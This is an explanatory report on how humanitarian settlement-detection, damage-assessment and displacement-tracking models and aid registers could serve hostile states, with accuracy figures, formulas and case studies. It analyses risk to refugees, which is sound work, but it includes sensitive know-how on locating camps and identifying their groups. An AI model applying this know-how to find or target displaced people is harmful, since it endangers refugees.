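# Dual Use of Humanitarian Satellite-Mapping and Population-Tracking Models by Hostile States

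## Humanitarian maps, tracking data and the meaning of dual use

Humanitarian mapping and tracking models are computer programs that help aid agencies find people in a crisis, count them and follow their movements. Some mark tents in satellite images. Others estimate which buildings a war has destroyed, or turn location traces from mobile phones into figures on displacement. Agencies use the results alongside registers of the people they assist. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, counted 41.6 million refugees and people in similar situations in 2025, according to the Oman Observer's *Fewer forced from homes in 2025, says UNHCR* (2026). The same maps, figures and registers could also help a government that wants to harm these people, because they can show where a persecuted group has settled, who belongs to it and what an attack destroyed.

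A family might flee its town after shelling wrecks its house, move around inside the country for some weeks and then cross a border into a refugee camp. By then it may appear in four kinds of data, held by different organisations.

### Four records of one family

Settlement detection models mark tents, huts and buildings in satellite images so that people can count them. UNHCR is testing one built by Google Research. DISHA, a UN-led data initiative, runs the platform, and the UN Satellite Centre, UNOSAT, helps to obtain the images and check the results. The Joint Data Center's *Automate and scale shelter detection using artificial intelligence and high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) explains that about 8.7 million forcibly displaced people live in settlements, and that mapping by hand is slow and expensive at a time when aid budgets are falling. Planners want to know where shelters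 stand before they send a survey team or a delivery. They also need to know where shelters should not be built. Satellite-based risk analysis became a regular part of choosing sites after floods at Ethiopia's Leitchuor camp in 2014, according to UNITAR, the UN training institute that houses UNOSAT. UNHCR plans to publish the centre point of each shelter that the Google model detects.

A damage map may show the house a family left behind as a point. Analysts or a damage assessment model compare images from before and after an event and grade the damage. For the Gaza Strip, UNOSAT (2025) compared images of 11 October 2025 with earlier ones and found 198,273 affected structures, about 81% of the total, including 123,464 destroyed. By June 2026 UNOSAT's figure was 82%, according to the *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot* (2026) from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. Agencies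 need to know the number of damaged homes, not just structures, to plan shelter and rebuilding, so UNOSAT (2025) uses a 2017 dataset to look up how many housing units each building held. It counts all of a building's units as damaged if the building is destroyed or severely damaged, up to half if the damage is moderate, and up to a fifth if damage is only possible. UNOSAT labels the October map preliminary and not validated in the field.

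Displaced families can be tracked through their phones. Phone companies keep call detail records, logs of which phone used which cell tower and when. Flowminder's *The first use of mobile operator data for humanitarian operations* describes how researchers used these records after the 2010 Haiti earthquake to tell relief agencies where people had gone and how they were returning to Port-au-Prince. GPS data from phones are more exact. *Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (Iradukunda, Rowe and Pietrostefani, 2025), a University of Liverpool study of displacement in 2022, used locations from 25 million devices. Each raw record held only a device identifier, a time, a longitude and a latitude. The published results count displaced people by province and district and don't show individual families. The usual alternative was a monthly telephone survey of 2,000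 people, which was too small and too slow to show daily changes in a district. Companies often supply such data and sometimes fund the work. In the Philippines, Idzalika and co-authors developed a displacement method for DISHA with de-identified records from the operator Globe Telecom and funding from Google.org and a private foundation.

At the camp the family enters an aid register, the first record to identify it by name. UNHCR supported the individual registration of 1.9 million people in 88 countries in 2025, down from 2.7 million the year before, according to its *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026). Staff often also enrol people biometrically, by fingerprint, iris scan or face image. According to UNHCR's guidance on resettlement, a refugee's file may also contain family relationships, contact details and findings about the asylum claim. The family needs this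 record to prove its identity and receive services. The International Committee of the Red Cross also keeps such files, and says its data protection office approves new databases and advises on biometric data.

These records reveal more when combined. Outside camps, satellite images do not show which houses refugees live in, so UNHCR and WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, combined the register with satellite-derived maps in Cameroon. Darin, Dicko and colleagues report in *Smarter refugee surveys for a more effective humanitarian response* that they could locate 83% of registered refugees by matching the register with OpenStreetMap, a free online map. They then predicted how refugees were distributed across the country, inside and outside camps, in 100-metre squares, to help survey teams find people to interview. The map shows relative density rather than a reliable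 count for each square, but Darin and colleagues still warn that governments or others could misuse it for "detrimental policies that target refugees". They suggest publishing coarser figures or restricting access.

### What the images can show

Spatial resolution is the size of the area of ground one pixel covers. UNOSAT's Gaza images had resolutions of 30 and 50 centimetres. At 30 centimetres, a tent of four metres by five fills about 220 pixels, which is more than enough for a model to outline it. A person fills only one or two, so agencies usually estimate population by counting shelters and multiplying by an average household size. At the 30-metre resolution of Landsat, a series of US government satellites, the same tent takes up about 2% of one pixel and is not visible.

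Coarse images can still be useful. Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings*, combined Landsat images with night-time lights and building data to estimate living conditions in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia, over squares 6.72 kilometres wide. In squares that overlapped a camp, the estimates explained 66% of the variation in an index built from household surveys. UNHCR's main survey of this kind takes place only every two to five years, so planners could use the estimates in between. But a square that size covers both the camp and the villages around it, so nobody could use its estimate to pick out a household.

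Revisit time is how soon a satellite, or a fleet of them, can photograph the same place again, which limits how often a map can be updated. Actual updates are less frequent because clouds block the view and images and analysis cost money. In November 2023, UNOSAT had Gaza images taken 19 days apart. The last two gaps between images before the October 2025 map were about three months each, and the map came out 20 days after the image it was based on. That delay matters little when mapping ruined houses, but an image of a family travelling by road would be out of date long before anyone saw it.

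The accuracy of a detection model has two sides. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it detects:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = correct detections ÷ all real objects

*Mapping Reduced Accessibility to WASH Facilities in Rohingya Refugee Camps* (Ahn, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports typical figures for precision and recall. Its model outlined shelters in the crowded camps of Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, to work out where people lacked water pumps and latrines. The model's precision was 75.8%, meaning that about 76 of every 100 square metres it marked as shelter really were shelter. Its recall was 77.0%, meaning that it found 77 of every 100 square metres of real shelter. Raising one measure often lowers the other. An older type of model tested in the same study found slightly more of the real shelter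 (79.1%), but over a third of the area it marked was something else.

These errors are a nuisance for an aid planner, because missed shelters can mean too few latrines, but they would hardly matter to someone who only wants to know where the camp is. A model that is too inaccurate for a census can therefore still be accurate enough to be dangerous. Human checking helps planners deal with the errors. Quinn, Nyhan and colleagues, who reviewed humanitarian uses of such models and tested some on refugee settlements in Africa and the Middle East, recommended using the models to assist analysts rather than replace them.

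### Dual use and hostile states

Dual use is the capacity of one tool, dataset or skill to serve both a beneficial and a harmful purpose. The term's legal meaning is older and narrower. European Union export rules define dual-use items, including software, as those "that can be used for both civil and military purposes" (EUR-Lex, *Dual-use export controls*). This distinction fits aid data badly because civil bodies can also use the data to cause harm. An interior ministry, for example, could use a refugee register to round people up.

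*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews the ethics of crisis technologies, using drone swarms as its example. It argues that algorithms, datasets, expertise and even categories move between humanitarian, policing, border and military settings, often with no single moment of conversion, and that asking whether a technology could become a weapon misses most of this movement. A system for mapping floods may later support border surveillance, and a label that marks people as vulnerable in a rescue may mark them as easy targets elsewhere. Longo wrote the review within a Dutch project that develops swarms for soldiers and first responders together, so the two uses there share a budget from the start. The review presents these paths as possibilities to plan for, not as predictions. Its argument explains why a technology's good original purpose does little to determine its later use,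 since finding tents in an image takes the same skill whoever employs the analyst.

A hostile state is a government able and willing to harm the people described in the data. It may be the state they fled, the state that hosts them, an occupier or another party to a war. A government may be hostile to some people and not to others, and an election or a coup can change this while the database remains in place.

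One government can also be a host, donor, data supplier and threat at the same time. UNHCR registers refugees in cooperation with host governments and is helping some of them, including those of Chad and Ethiopia, take over the work. Governments pay for most humanitarian aid, which gives them a say in what agencies collect and report. They also supply data, such as the US Landsat images. UNOSAT's Gaza map uses some images whose copyright belongs to the French space agency, and its housing figures come from the Palestinian statistics bureau.

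Agencies' rules on sharing reflect this mixture. UNHCR's *Your Personal Data*, a notice for refugees in Britain, promises that UNHCR will not share their data with the authorities of their country of origin, but allows sharing with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, where there is a legitimate basis such as consent. In resettlement, UNHCR sends a refugee's file to the state that may take them in, because the state needs it to decide. Such rules make sense when the danger comes from the country of origin, but they offer less protection to refugees whose host state turns against them or passes on their details, as Bangladesh did when it gave Myanmar data on Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar.

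### Surveillance, targeting and persecution

Surveillance is watching people over time. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that it is not always harmful. Earlier research associates the harm with monitoring people without their consent, sometimes whole populations, and with singling out political dissent. Targeting means choosing what or whom to attack. Persecution is mistreating people because of who they are or what they believe, and it includes forcing refugees back to a country where they are in danger. Each harm requires different information, and the four kinds of data differ in how much of it they contain.

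| | Place | Time | Group identity | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent in an image | Exact | Date of the image | Only if others know who lives in the camp | No |
| Home in a damage map | Exact | Between two image dates | Only if others know who lived there | No |
| Phone in a movement estimate | District or town; exact in raw GPS data | Day; to the minute or better in raw data | Rarely | No, but raw data carry a device identifier |
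| Record in an aid register | Camp or described address | Date of last update | Nationality, often the reason for flight | Yes |

Surveillance requires repeated records of where people are and when. Counts are enough to monitor a population, but following one person requires an identifier that stays the same from day to day, which can be a device ID instead of a name. A location is enough to target a building, but people move, so attacking them also requires recent information. Live phone data might provide this, but most satellite maps are not updated often enough. Persecution depends on group identity. A government needs a name, a face or a fingerprint to arrest or deport a particular dissident, but to drive out everyone in a camp it only needs to know which group lives there.

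Removing names from a dataset therefore protects people against only some of these harms. The Data Responsibility Working Group's *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), guidance for the whole aid system, calls what is left demographically identifiable information, meaning data that can identify a group by ethnicity, religion, location or similar traits. It classes this as non-personal data, which privacy law usually doesn't protect, but says that non-personal data can also be sensitive. How sensitive it is depends on the setting and may change over time. For example, a map of refugees' tents can be harmless in a country that protects them but dangerous in one that is about to expel them.

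### Grades of evidence

Much writing about aid data does not separate actual harm from possible harm. *Data Incident Management*, from OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data, uses "data incident" both for events that have caused harm and for those that could. That is sensible for an agency that wants its staff to report problems early, but a reader who wants to know how often aid data have hurt people needs finer distinctions. The Centre provides these by dividing an incident into four parts: a source of the threat, an event, a weakness that made the event possible, and an adverse impact. In one of its invented examples, armed men raid an office and seize unencrypted hard drives with data on aid recipients.

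Documented harm requires evidence for every step in the chain, including that the use of the data led to people being harmed. The case belongs in this grade if witnesses or records show that the armed men used the drives to find and arrest someone on the list. This standard is hard to meet because a state that uses aid data against people has strong reasons to hide it and may have had other ways of finding them.

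Documented exposure without proven harm covers cases in which data reached someone who should not have had them, or who could use them against the people described, but nothing further is documented. The raid alone would count. A 2021 hack that affected the US aid agency USAID, Catholic Relief Services and over 150 other organisations also counts. OCHA's *Towards enhanced data responsibility in humanitarian action* says only that the hack "may have compromised" information on aid recipients and staff, so even the extent of the exposure is uncertain. A breach such as the one at the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, in 2026 starts in this grade and moves up only if someone shows what the intruders did with the data.

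Plausible misuse is the weakest grade. It applies when a tool or dataset could serve a hostile state but no known event connects the two, even if there are good reasons to expect that such a state would want it. Longo's flood-mapping system that ends up at a border is one example. Another is the map of refugees in Cameroon, for which Darin and colleagues describe a possible misuse but report no actual one.

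## Finding camps and counting people in satellite images

Aid workers counted tents in satellite images by eye before they had models to do it. Checchi, Stewart and colleagues (2013), in *Validity and feasibility of a satellite imagery-based method for rapid estimation*, tested this method at 11 sites in seven countries. Two analysts marked every dwelling they could see, and the team multiplied their average count by a figure for people per dwelling from published reports. Each site took two to five working days. A settlement detection model speeds up the marking but leaves the rest of the method much the same.

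### From an image to a population figure

The work starts with an image sharp enough to show single dwellings, usually at a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. Satellites that take such sharp images cannot send down pictures of the whole Earth, so their operators photograph the places customers request. The newest sharp image of a remote area may therefore be several years old, as Quinn, Nyhan and colleagues (2018) explain in *Humanitarian applications of machine learning with remote-sensing data*. A customer can order a new image and may get it within days if the sky is clear.

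People then label the dwellings in a sample of images. Quinn and colleagues cut their images into tiles of 300 by 300 pixels and traced 87,137 structures by hand. Labelling takes judgement because a makeshift shelter three metres across is six pixels wide when each pixel covers 50 centimetres, and a shelter built from local branches and grass can look like a bush.

The labelled tiles are used to train a neural network. The network predicts where the dwellings are, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the hand-drawn outlines. Quinn and colleagues started with a network already trained on ordinary photographs, because tiles from a dozen settlements are too similar to train one from scratch. They also rotated and flipped the tiles and changed their brightness to add variety. Training took two to three hours on a machine with four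 graphics processors.

After that, the network can mark dwellings in new images. It took about 18 seconds per square kilometre on one processor, so it could search 1,000 square kilometres in five hours. An experienced analyst can take days on a single large camp. Speed is the main advantage a model gives an aid agency or anyone else. A person can easily count tents in a camp whose location is known, but would need much longer to search a whole province for unknown camps.

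An analyst then corrects the result by hand. False marks are a bigger problem than missed dwellings because they take longer to find and delete, and if there are too many mistakes, the analyst is better off starting over. The corrections can also be used as new training examples to adapt the network to that camp.

The last step, multiplying the number of dwellings by the average number of people in each, looks like the easy part, but it can ruin a good count. Checchi and colleagues compared their estimates with censuses, registers and other reliable counts, and their errors ranged from 2% to 52%. Five of the 11 sites show how varied the results were:

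| Site | Estimate from images | Reference population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakuma, Kenya | 88,457 | 90,457 | −2% |
| Bairro Esturro, Mozambique | 8,940 | 9,523 | −6% |
| Sherkole, Ethiopia | 8,355 | 13,958 | −40% |
| Champs-de-Mars, Haiti | 12,513 | 23,214 | −46% |
| Mugunga III, DR Congo | 2,986 | 1,969 | +52% |

At Sherkole the two analysts agreed closely on the number of huts, but the population estimate failed because the only available report on occupancy gave 3.1 people per dwelling, which the team found implausible. At Champs-de-Mars, an earthquake camp in Port-au-Prince, the occupancy figure was about right, but tents and tarpaulins blended together in the images, and the analysts counted 2,361 shelters, while a census had found 4,542. The good result at Bairro Esturro was partly luck, because the analysts missed some houses and used too high an occupancy figure, and the two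 errors nearly cancelled out.

Checchi and colleagues thought an error of up to 30% in a population estimate was acceptable for the first food, water and vaccination plans at a site nobody could reach, because the alternative was guesswork. They thought it was too large once agencies could count people on the ground.

### Camps that the model has not seen

A model is most useful in an emergency if it works on a camp that did not exist when it was trained. Quinn and colleagues tested this with 13 images of settlements in South Sudan, Iraq and Nigeria. For each settlement, they trained a network on the others and then ran it on that one. They scored it by average precision, which combines precision and recall at different confidence levels into one number between 0 and 1.

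The mean score was 0.75, but scores varied widely. K-18, a camp in Iraq, scored 0.93 and Wau in South Sudan scored 0.39. Wau had about 40,000 structures per square kilometre, compared with about 2,500 at K-18, and the network had trouble telling adjoining roofs apart. Colour didn't seem to matter much, since the K-18 image was greyscale. The scoring was also fairly lenient, because a mark counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by more than a quarter of the area the two covered together.

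The team then added labelled examples from half of the target camp to each network's training data, but the mean score on the other half rose only to 0.78. Khaldiyah in Iraq improved from 0.78 to 0.92, while a few settlements got slightly worse. The test area had also changed, so small differences may mean little. Quinn and colleagues concluded that full automation was not yet practical for most humanitarian tasks, where a rough answer can be "worse than useless". But they also published a map of the network's marks at HTC, another Iraqi camp, which shows the camp's layout clearly despite some false marks.

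Other detectors also perform worse in unfamiliar places. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of detecting vehicles in Middle Eastern images as a sign of displacement. An existing model found 20% of the vehicles, while one trained on images from the region found 68%.

*PulseSatellite* (Logar, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) describes a web tool that UNOSAT and UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation lab, built for correcting and retraining models. An analyst picks a model, such as a general shelter detector or a version of it for desert camps, runs it, corrects some tiles and retrains it on the spot. In independent tests, this raised the share of a camp that the model mapped from 77.3% to 94.7%, and 94.4% of the final marks were correct. Logar and colleagues judged the results good enough for humanitarian work and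 made the tool available to international and humanitarian organisations.

Later work tried to reduce the amount of labelling needed. *Leveraging Segment Anything Model in Identifying Buildings within Refugee Camps* (Gao, 2024) presented SAM4Refugee, which builds on Segment Anything, a Meta model that outlines objects in many kinds of images. Meta trained the original model on a billion outlines, but it performed poorly on camps without further training. At Nduta in Tanzania, only 4% of the area it marked was building. Gao left the original model unchanged and added small trainable layers to it. Gao measured accuracy by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. The adapted model scored between 0.58 and 0.73 at five camps with the larger training sets, and between 0.56 and 0.71 with the smaller ones.

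Older networks depended much more on labels than the adapted model did. At Dagahaley in Kenya, one older network's score fell from 0.35 to 0.14 when Gao cut the training data, while the adapted model's fell only from 0.62 to 0.56. Gao trained and tested on different parts of the same camps, so these results don't show how well the adapted model would work at a new camp. The work needed a single gaming graphics card, and the code for every step is public, so anyone with suitable images could repeat it. PulseSatellite's makers, by contrast, can decide who gets an account.

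It is misleading to compare the precision and recall of the Rohingya camp model from the previous section with PulseSatellite's higher scores from five years earlier. Ahn and colleagues scored shelter outlines pixel by pixel in some of the most crowded camps in the world, and no analyst corrected the output. Their advance was in using unlabelled images. One network drew rough outlines, Segment Anything redrew them, and a second network learned from the areas where the two sets of outlines agreed. This let the team map the camps in 2022 and 2025, although its hand-drawn outlines dated from 2018, 2019 and 2021. Those outlines came from the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a public website for aid data. Anyone building a new model can therefore train it on maps that agencies publish for planning.

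In *Mapping Refugee Camps with AI*, Gupta, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) released a benchmark dataset for the same purpose, because automated mapping needs examples that show the distinctive features of camps. They estimate that over 6.6 million people live in refugee camps, most of which lack a complete, current map.

The Google model that UNHCR is testing is meant to work at a much larger scale. DISHA reported in 2026 that the model maps settlements in "minutes instead of months", so that agencies can keep their maps up to date. DISHA also lists a first count of shelters in new settlements with no earlier data among the intended uses. The model's speed does not show that it is accurate, and one aim of the UNHCR trial is to produce evidence on accuracy, according to the Joint Data Center.

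### Buildings from free images

All of these models need sharp images, which are often expensive or out of date. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the whole world every two to five days, and anyone can download the images. But their sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide, so a tent measuring four metres by five covers a fifth of one pixel.

*High-Resolution Building and Road Detection from Sentinel-2* (Sirko, Brempong and colleagues, 2024), a Google Research paper, describes a way around this. Successive Sentinel-2 images are not perfectly aligned, so a pixel covers a slightly different patch of ground each time. A stack of 32 images therefore contains detail that no single image has. To extract it, the team used a "teacher" model to mark buildings in sharp 50-centimetre images, then trained a "student" model to produce the same marks from a stack of Sentinel-2 images of the same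 place. The student learned from over 12 million examples, far more than people could have labelled by hand.

The student's building maps scored 79.0% on a measure of overlap with hand-drawn outlines, about what a model would achieve with a single image at four-metre resolution. The teacher scored 85.5%. In squares 192 metres wide, the student's counts explained 91% of the variation in the true number of buildings and were off by fewer than six buildings on average.

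Google has published the resulting data for Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America. The model also works on Sentinel-2 images from earlier years, and Sirko and colleagues show the Pagirinya refugee settlement in Uganda appearing during its construction. They had not measured how quickly the model detects such changes. In very cloudy places, such as parts of Equatorial Guinea, it can take more than two years to collect 32 usable images, so a new camp there might not show up for a long time. Buildings in deserts and very small buildings made of natural materials are also hard to detect, and people who have just fled often live in such buildings.

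Sirko and colleagues write that better image analysis raises potential issues "both in terms of unintended consequences and from malicious use". They don't say what malicious use might look like, who might attempt it or what could be done about it. The rest of the passage is about mistakes in aid work, such as missing a settlement that needs help or wasting supplies on one that doesn't exist. The passage shows that the team knew of the risk of misuse when it released the data, but gives readers little help in judging how serious that risk is.

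Models that weren't designed to find camps can still reveal them. *TEMPO* (2025) presents a global model of building density and height, and one of its examples is Métché, a camp in eastern Chad. The camp opened in late 2023 and houses tens of thousands of people who fled the war in Sudan. The model's map of changes between 2020 and 2025 shows a dense cluster of new structures there on land that had been nearly empty.

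### Spreading a census over a map

A building map shows where people could live, and a census says how many live in each district. Gridded population maps combine the two by dividing a country into small squares and estimating the number of people in each. The technique is called dasymetric mapping. In its simplest form it shares out a district's census total in proportion to the buildings:

- people in a square = people in the district × (built area in the square ÷ built area in the district)

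If a district has 10,000 inhabitants, a square containing 2% of its built area gets 200 people, and a square with no buildings gets none. LandScan, a map from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, uses buildings along with other limits such as water and public spaces, according to *Methods for Determining the Uncertainty of Population Estimates Derived from Satellite Imagery*. WorldPop's maps have squares about 100 metres wide and Meta's about 30 metres. Google's Open Buildings contains building outlines but no population figures, and mapmakers can use the outlines to decide where to place people.

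These maps look more exact than they are. *Uncovering large inconsistencies* compares the settlement maps from Google, Meta and Microsoft in 44 African countries, which often differ on where the settlements are. Camps newer than the census cause another error. The census total does not include the refugees, so the formula counts some of the villagers as living in the tents.

Camp administrators often have a recent population total, which solves this. Ahn and colleagues took the population of each Rohingya camp and spread it over the shelter area their model had detected, in squares 50 metres wide. Where no usable total exists, researchers can survey a sample of places and use the buildings to estimate the population elsewhere. *Census-independent population mapping in northern Nigeria* describes this approach and cites an earlier test in Bo, Sierra Leone, in which people per building gave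 better estimates than people per square metre of roof.

### Good enough to find a camp

Suppose a camp has 1,000 tents with five people in each, and a model has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.85.

- tents found: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- total marks: 900 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1,059
- false marks: 1,059 − 900 = 159
- tents missed: 1,000 − 900 = 100
- estimated population: 1,059 × 5 = 5,295

The true population is 5,000, so the estimate is 5.9% too high. This is closer than you would expect from either accuracy figure, because the missed tents and the false marks partly cancel out. The model's count equals the true count multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so it is exactly right when recall and precision are equal, even if both are low.

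Someone handing out food can't rely on this. The 100 missed tents hold 500 people, and the 159 bushes and rocks marked as tents would be allotted rations for 795. If most of the missed tents are in one crowded corner of the camp, people there won't get enough food. A wrong assumption about how many people live in each tent can throw the estimate off more than the model's errors do. If each tent holds six people instead of five, the camp holds 6,000 people and the same estimate is 12% too low.

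Now take a much worse model, with a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.50. It makes 600 marks, half of them wrong, and estimates 3,000 people. No agency should plan rations with a figure that is 40% too low. But 300 correct marks close together, in a place where an older map shows nothing, are plenty to reveal a settlement. If the model missed each tent independently of the others, it would miss every tent in a group of 20 less than once in 1,000 times. In practice the misses are not independent, because people in the same camp tend to build with the same materials, and a model that cannot recognise a grass hut may miss a whole village of them.

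Knowing that a settlement exists, and that people still live there, can be valuable by itself. During a polio outbreak in Borno, a conflict-ridden state in Nigeria, a vaccination programme needed to know which villages were still inhabited. *Finding inhabited settlements and tracking vaccination progress* describes how analysts compared images from several dates to see whether plants had grown over the paths and courtyards. The resulting list was meant to help find children to vaccinate, but an army that wanted to clear the area could also use it.

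This misuse is plausible, but neither Quinn and colleagues nor Sirko and colleagues report a case in which a hostile state found people with such a model. The models may also add less than one might fear. A host government already knows where its official camps are, and the analysts who worked for Checchi and colleagues worked without a model, and most had no mapping experience. The models would be most useful to a state looking for small, new or hidden settlements over a large area. Those are often the hardest settlements for the models to detect, but each improvement made for aid work reduces that protection.

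### What the images leave out

Satellite images contain no names and are generally too coarse to show individual people, although Quinn and colleagues note that crowds and sometimes people's shadows can be visible. Drones can fly low enough to photograph individuals, but a picture from above doesn't show a person's ethnicity or religion.

Satellite imagery also does not show who is a combatant. A tent looks the same from above whether a family or a group of fighters sleeps in it. Checchi and colleagues' analysts sometimes couldn't tell homes from market stalls, and often disagreed about which structures were tents, huts or houses. A model trained on labels like these cannot learn distinctions that the labellers could not see. Anyone who claims to have identified fighters from the shape of a camp is either relying on other information or guessing.

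Group identity is much easier to add, because for most camps it is public. Gao's paper gives the usual short description of each study site: Kutupalong houses Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, Nduta was set up for Burundians, and Minawao shelters Nigerians. Anyone who matches a detected settlement to one of these camps also learns which group lives there. Anti, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *A New Expanded Dataset to Study Refugee Camps in Sub-Saharan Africa 1999–2024*, have made the matching easier by collecting the locations and populations of camps over 25 years. They built the dataset because researchers who study how camps develop had no reliable public source that tracked camps systematically.

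The second dataset limits how much the combination can reveal. If several groups live in a camp, its name is little help in identifying which group occupies a particular tent. Kakuma, for example, had Southern Sudanese, Somali and other refugees when Checchi and colleagues studied it. Telling the groups apart would require a list of which group lives in which block, or the aid register itself.

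## Detecting damaged and destroyed buildings

A damage assessment model usually needs images from before and after the event, whereas a settlement detection model needs only one image. Experts still make most damage maps by eye. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) explains that rapid mapping services such as the European Union's Copernicus can deliver a map within a few hours but struggle when several disasters happen at once. Researchers have tried to automate the work with optical images (ordinary photographs from space) and with radar.

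### Comparing photographs

An optical model usually works in two steps. It first outlines the buildings in an image taken before the damage, because a collapsed building may leave no outline to find. It then uses those outlines to locate each building in the later image and grade its damage.

The before and after images never match perfectly, since the satellite's angle and the height of the sun differ. *Machine Learning (ML) to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022), a literature survey for the US Defense Department, describes how a Google team tested four network designs on images of the 2010 Haiti earthquake. The best design used a separate network to reduce each image to a set of abstract features, then subtracted one set from the other. This handled misaligned images better than comparing pixels did. Given one damaged and one undamaged building, the model would rate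 the damaged one as more likely to be damaged about 83% of the time.

Researchers do not agree on what a damage-detection model should produce. Some models only detect whether a square of the image contains damage, while others label every pixel or grade every building, so their scores are often not comparable. Cioppa and colleagues warn about the grade "possibly damaged", which many maps use. It records the analyst's doubt rather than a physical condition, so a model trained on it learns to predict when analysts are unsure.

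### xBD and the xView2 challenge

Many optical models were trained on xBD, a public dataset of 22,068 satellite images from 19 natural disasters, including earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019). The images cover 45,362 square kilometres. The dataset's 850,736 building outlines seem to include each building twice, once before and once after the disaster, because the building counts for the damage grades add up to exactly half that number.

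| Grade | What the annotators looked for | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burns or structural damage | 313,033 |
| Minor damage | Partly burnt, visible cracks, missing roof parts or water around the building | 36,860 |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof collapsed, or water or mud all around | 29,904 |
| Destroyed | Scorched, collapsed, covered by water or mud, or gone | 31,560 |
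| Unclassified | No grade given | 14,011 |

Experts from NASA, the US disaster agency FEMA and the California Air National Guard checked a random sample of the grades and found 2–3% of them wrong. The uneven numbers cause more trouble than these mistakes do. A model that called every building undamaged would be right about 75% of the time, so Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues used the F1 score instead, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

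- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Their own simple model scored 0.66 for undamaged buildings, 0.47 for destroyed ones, 0.14 for minor damage and 0.01 for major damage. It recognised fewer than one in 200 buildings with major damage, and often graded the damage as minor.

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), an office of the US Defense Department that brings commercial technology into the military, ran the xView2 challenge, which invited anyone to submit a better model. *xFBD* (2022) explains that entries were compared with the human labels pixel by pixel, with 30% of the score coming from the F1 score for finding buildings and 70% from the F1 score for grading damage. DIU's *xView Challenge Series* reports over 2,000 submissions and a winner that was 266% more accurate than the government's own model. It also reports an "80% damage assessment success rate" without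 defining it. Because the official score was based on pixels, the figure probably doesn't mean that the models graded four out of five buildings correctly. Responders later used the best models after the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020 and the California wildfires of 2020.

xView2 did not test its entrants on disasters missing from the training data. The BRIGHT Challenge did so in 2026, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*. Entrants received an optical image from before each disaster and a radar image from after it, and had to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. The training data covered 14 events, and disaster types in the dataset include armed conflict. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is strict, because a building counts only if both its outline and its label are right.

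The best team scored 0.513 on new images of disasters covered by the training data. The same team scored only 0.069 on two new disasters, a Californian wildfire and a Jamaican hurricane, and the highest score any team achieved on them was 0.182. Chen and colleagues conclude that success on known disasters does not predict success on new ones, although almost every real use involves a new one. This affects anyone who would use such a model in a war, where the buildings and weapons may be unlike any in its training data.

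### What the Pentagon's sponsorship shows

The Defense Department funded the work on xBD, and two of the dataset's creators worked at DIU. The competition's winners could be considered for follow-on work with the department, according to SpaceNews. Gupta, the lead author of the xBD paper, told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that the aim was to "get operational use cases out into the [Defense Department] community", and that helping first responders was the best way to do it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, was a partner, and DIU lists it as a user of the results, along with UNOSAT and the World Bank.

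This is good evidence that the US military wanted automatic damage assessment and planned to adopt it, but not that anyone used an xView2 model to assess a strike. Military units also respond to disasters at home, and the California Air National Guard, another listed user, helped design the damage scale for that purpose. The announcement on the website of the Department of War, the Defense Department's current name, describes the damage to be assessed as "caused by natural disasters".

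The sponsor's identity may also matter less than it seems. The dataset and the code for several models are public, so any army could use them to train a model, even if a charity had funded all the work.

### Comparing radar echoes

Clouds and smoke often hide the ground when people need a damage map. Synthetic aperture radar can image the ground through both by sending out microwave pulses and recording their echoes. Each echo has a strength, called backscatter, and a phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle when it returns.

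The simplest method uses only the strength. For each patch of ground, software calculates a log-ratio:

- D = log(I_after ÷ I_before)

I_before is the typical backscatter from the patch in images taken before the event, and I_after is the backscatter from the same patch afterwards. If nothing has changed, the two are equal and D is 0. Because the formula uses a logarithm, doubling the echo and halving it shift D by the same amount in opposite directions. The software marks a patch as changed if D is further from 0 than a chosen threshold. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.4 would require the echo to become about 1.5 times as strong or to lose about a third of its strength. D does not show why the echo changed, and ploughing a field can shift D as much as flattening a house.

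Coherence methods also use the phase. Coherence measures how closely the echoes in two radar images match, on a scale from 0 to 1. Radar waves are between 1 and 30 centimetres long, and changes of that size can lower the coherence even if a pixel is many metres wide. Coherence also falls without any damage, for instance when leaves move. *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021) therefore first establishes how coherence normally behaves at each pixel, then looks for pixels where coherence between images from before and after the event is much lower than usual.

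Coherence is generally more accurate than backscatter, but it requires complex processing and loses some resolution. *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses backscatter so that aid workers without specialist training can run it on Google's servers. The team built it with the International Committee of the Red Cross. It compares a year of free images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites with images from a later three-month period, and estimates the probability of damage for each 10-metre square. The team trained it on UNOSAT's hand-made damage maps of four areas in Ukraine and tested it on 14 others.

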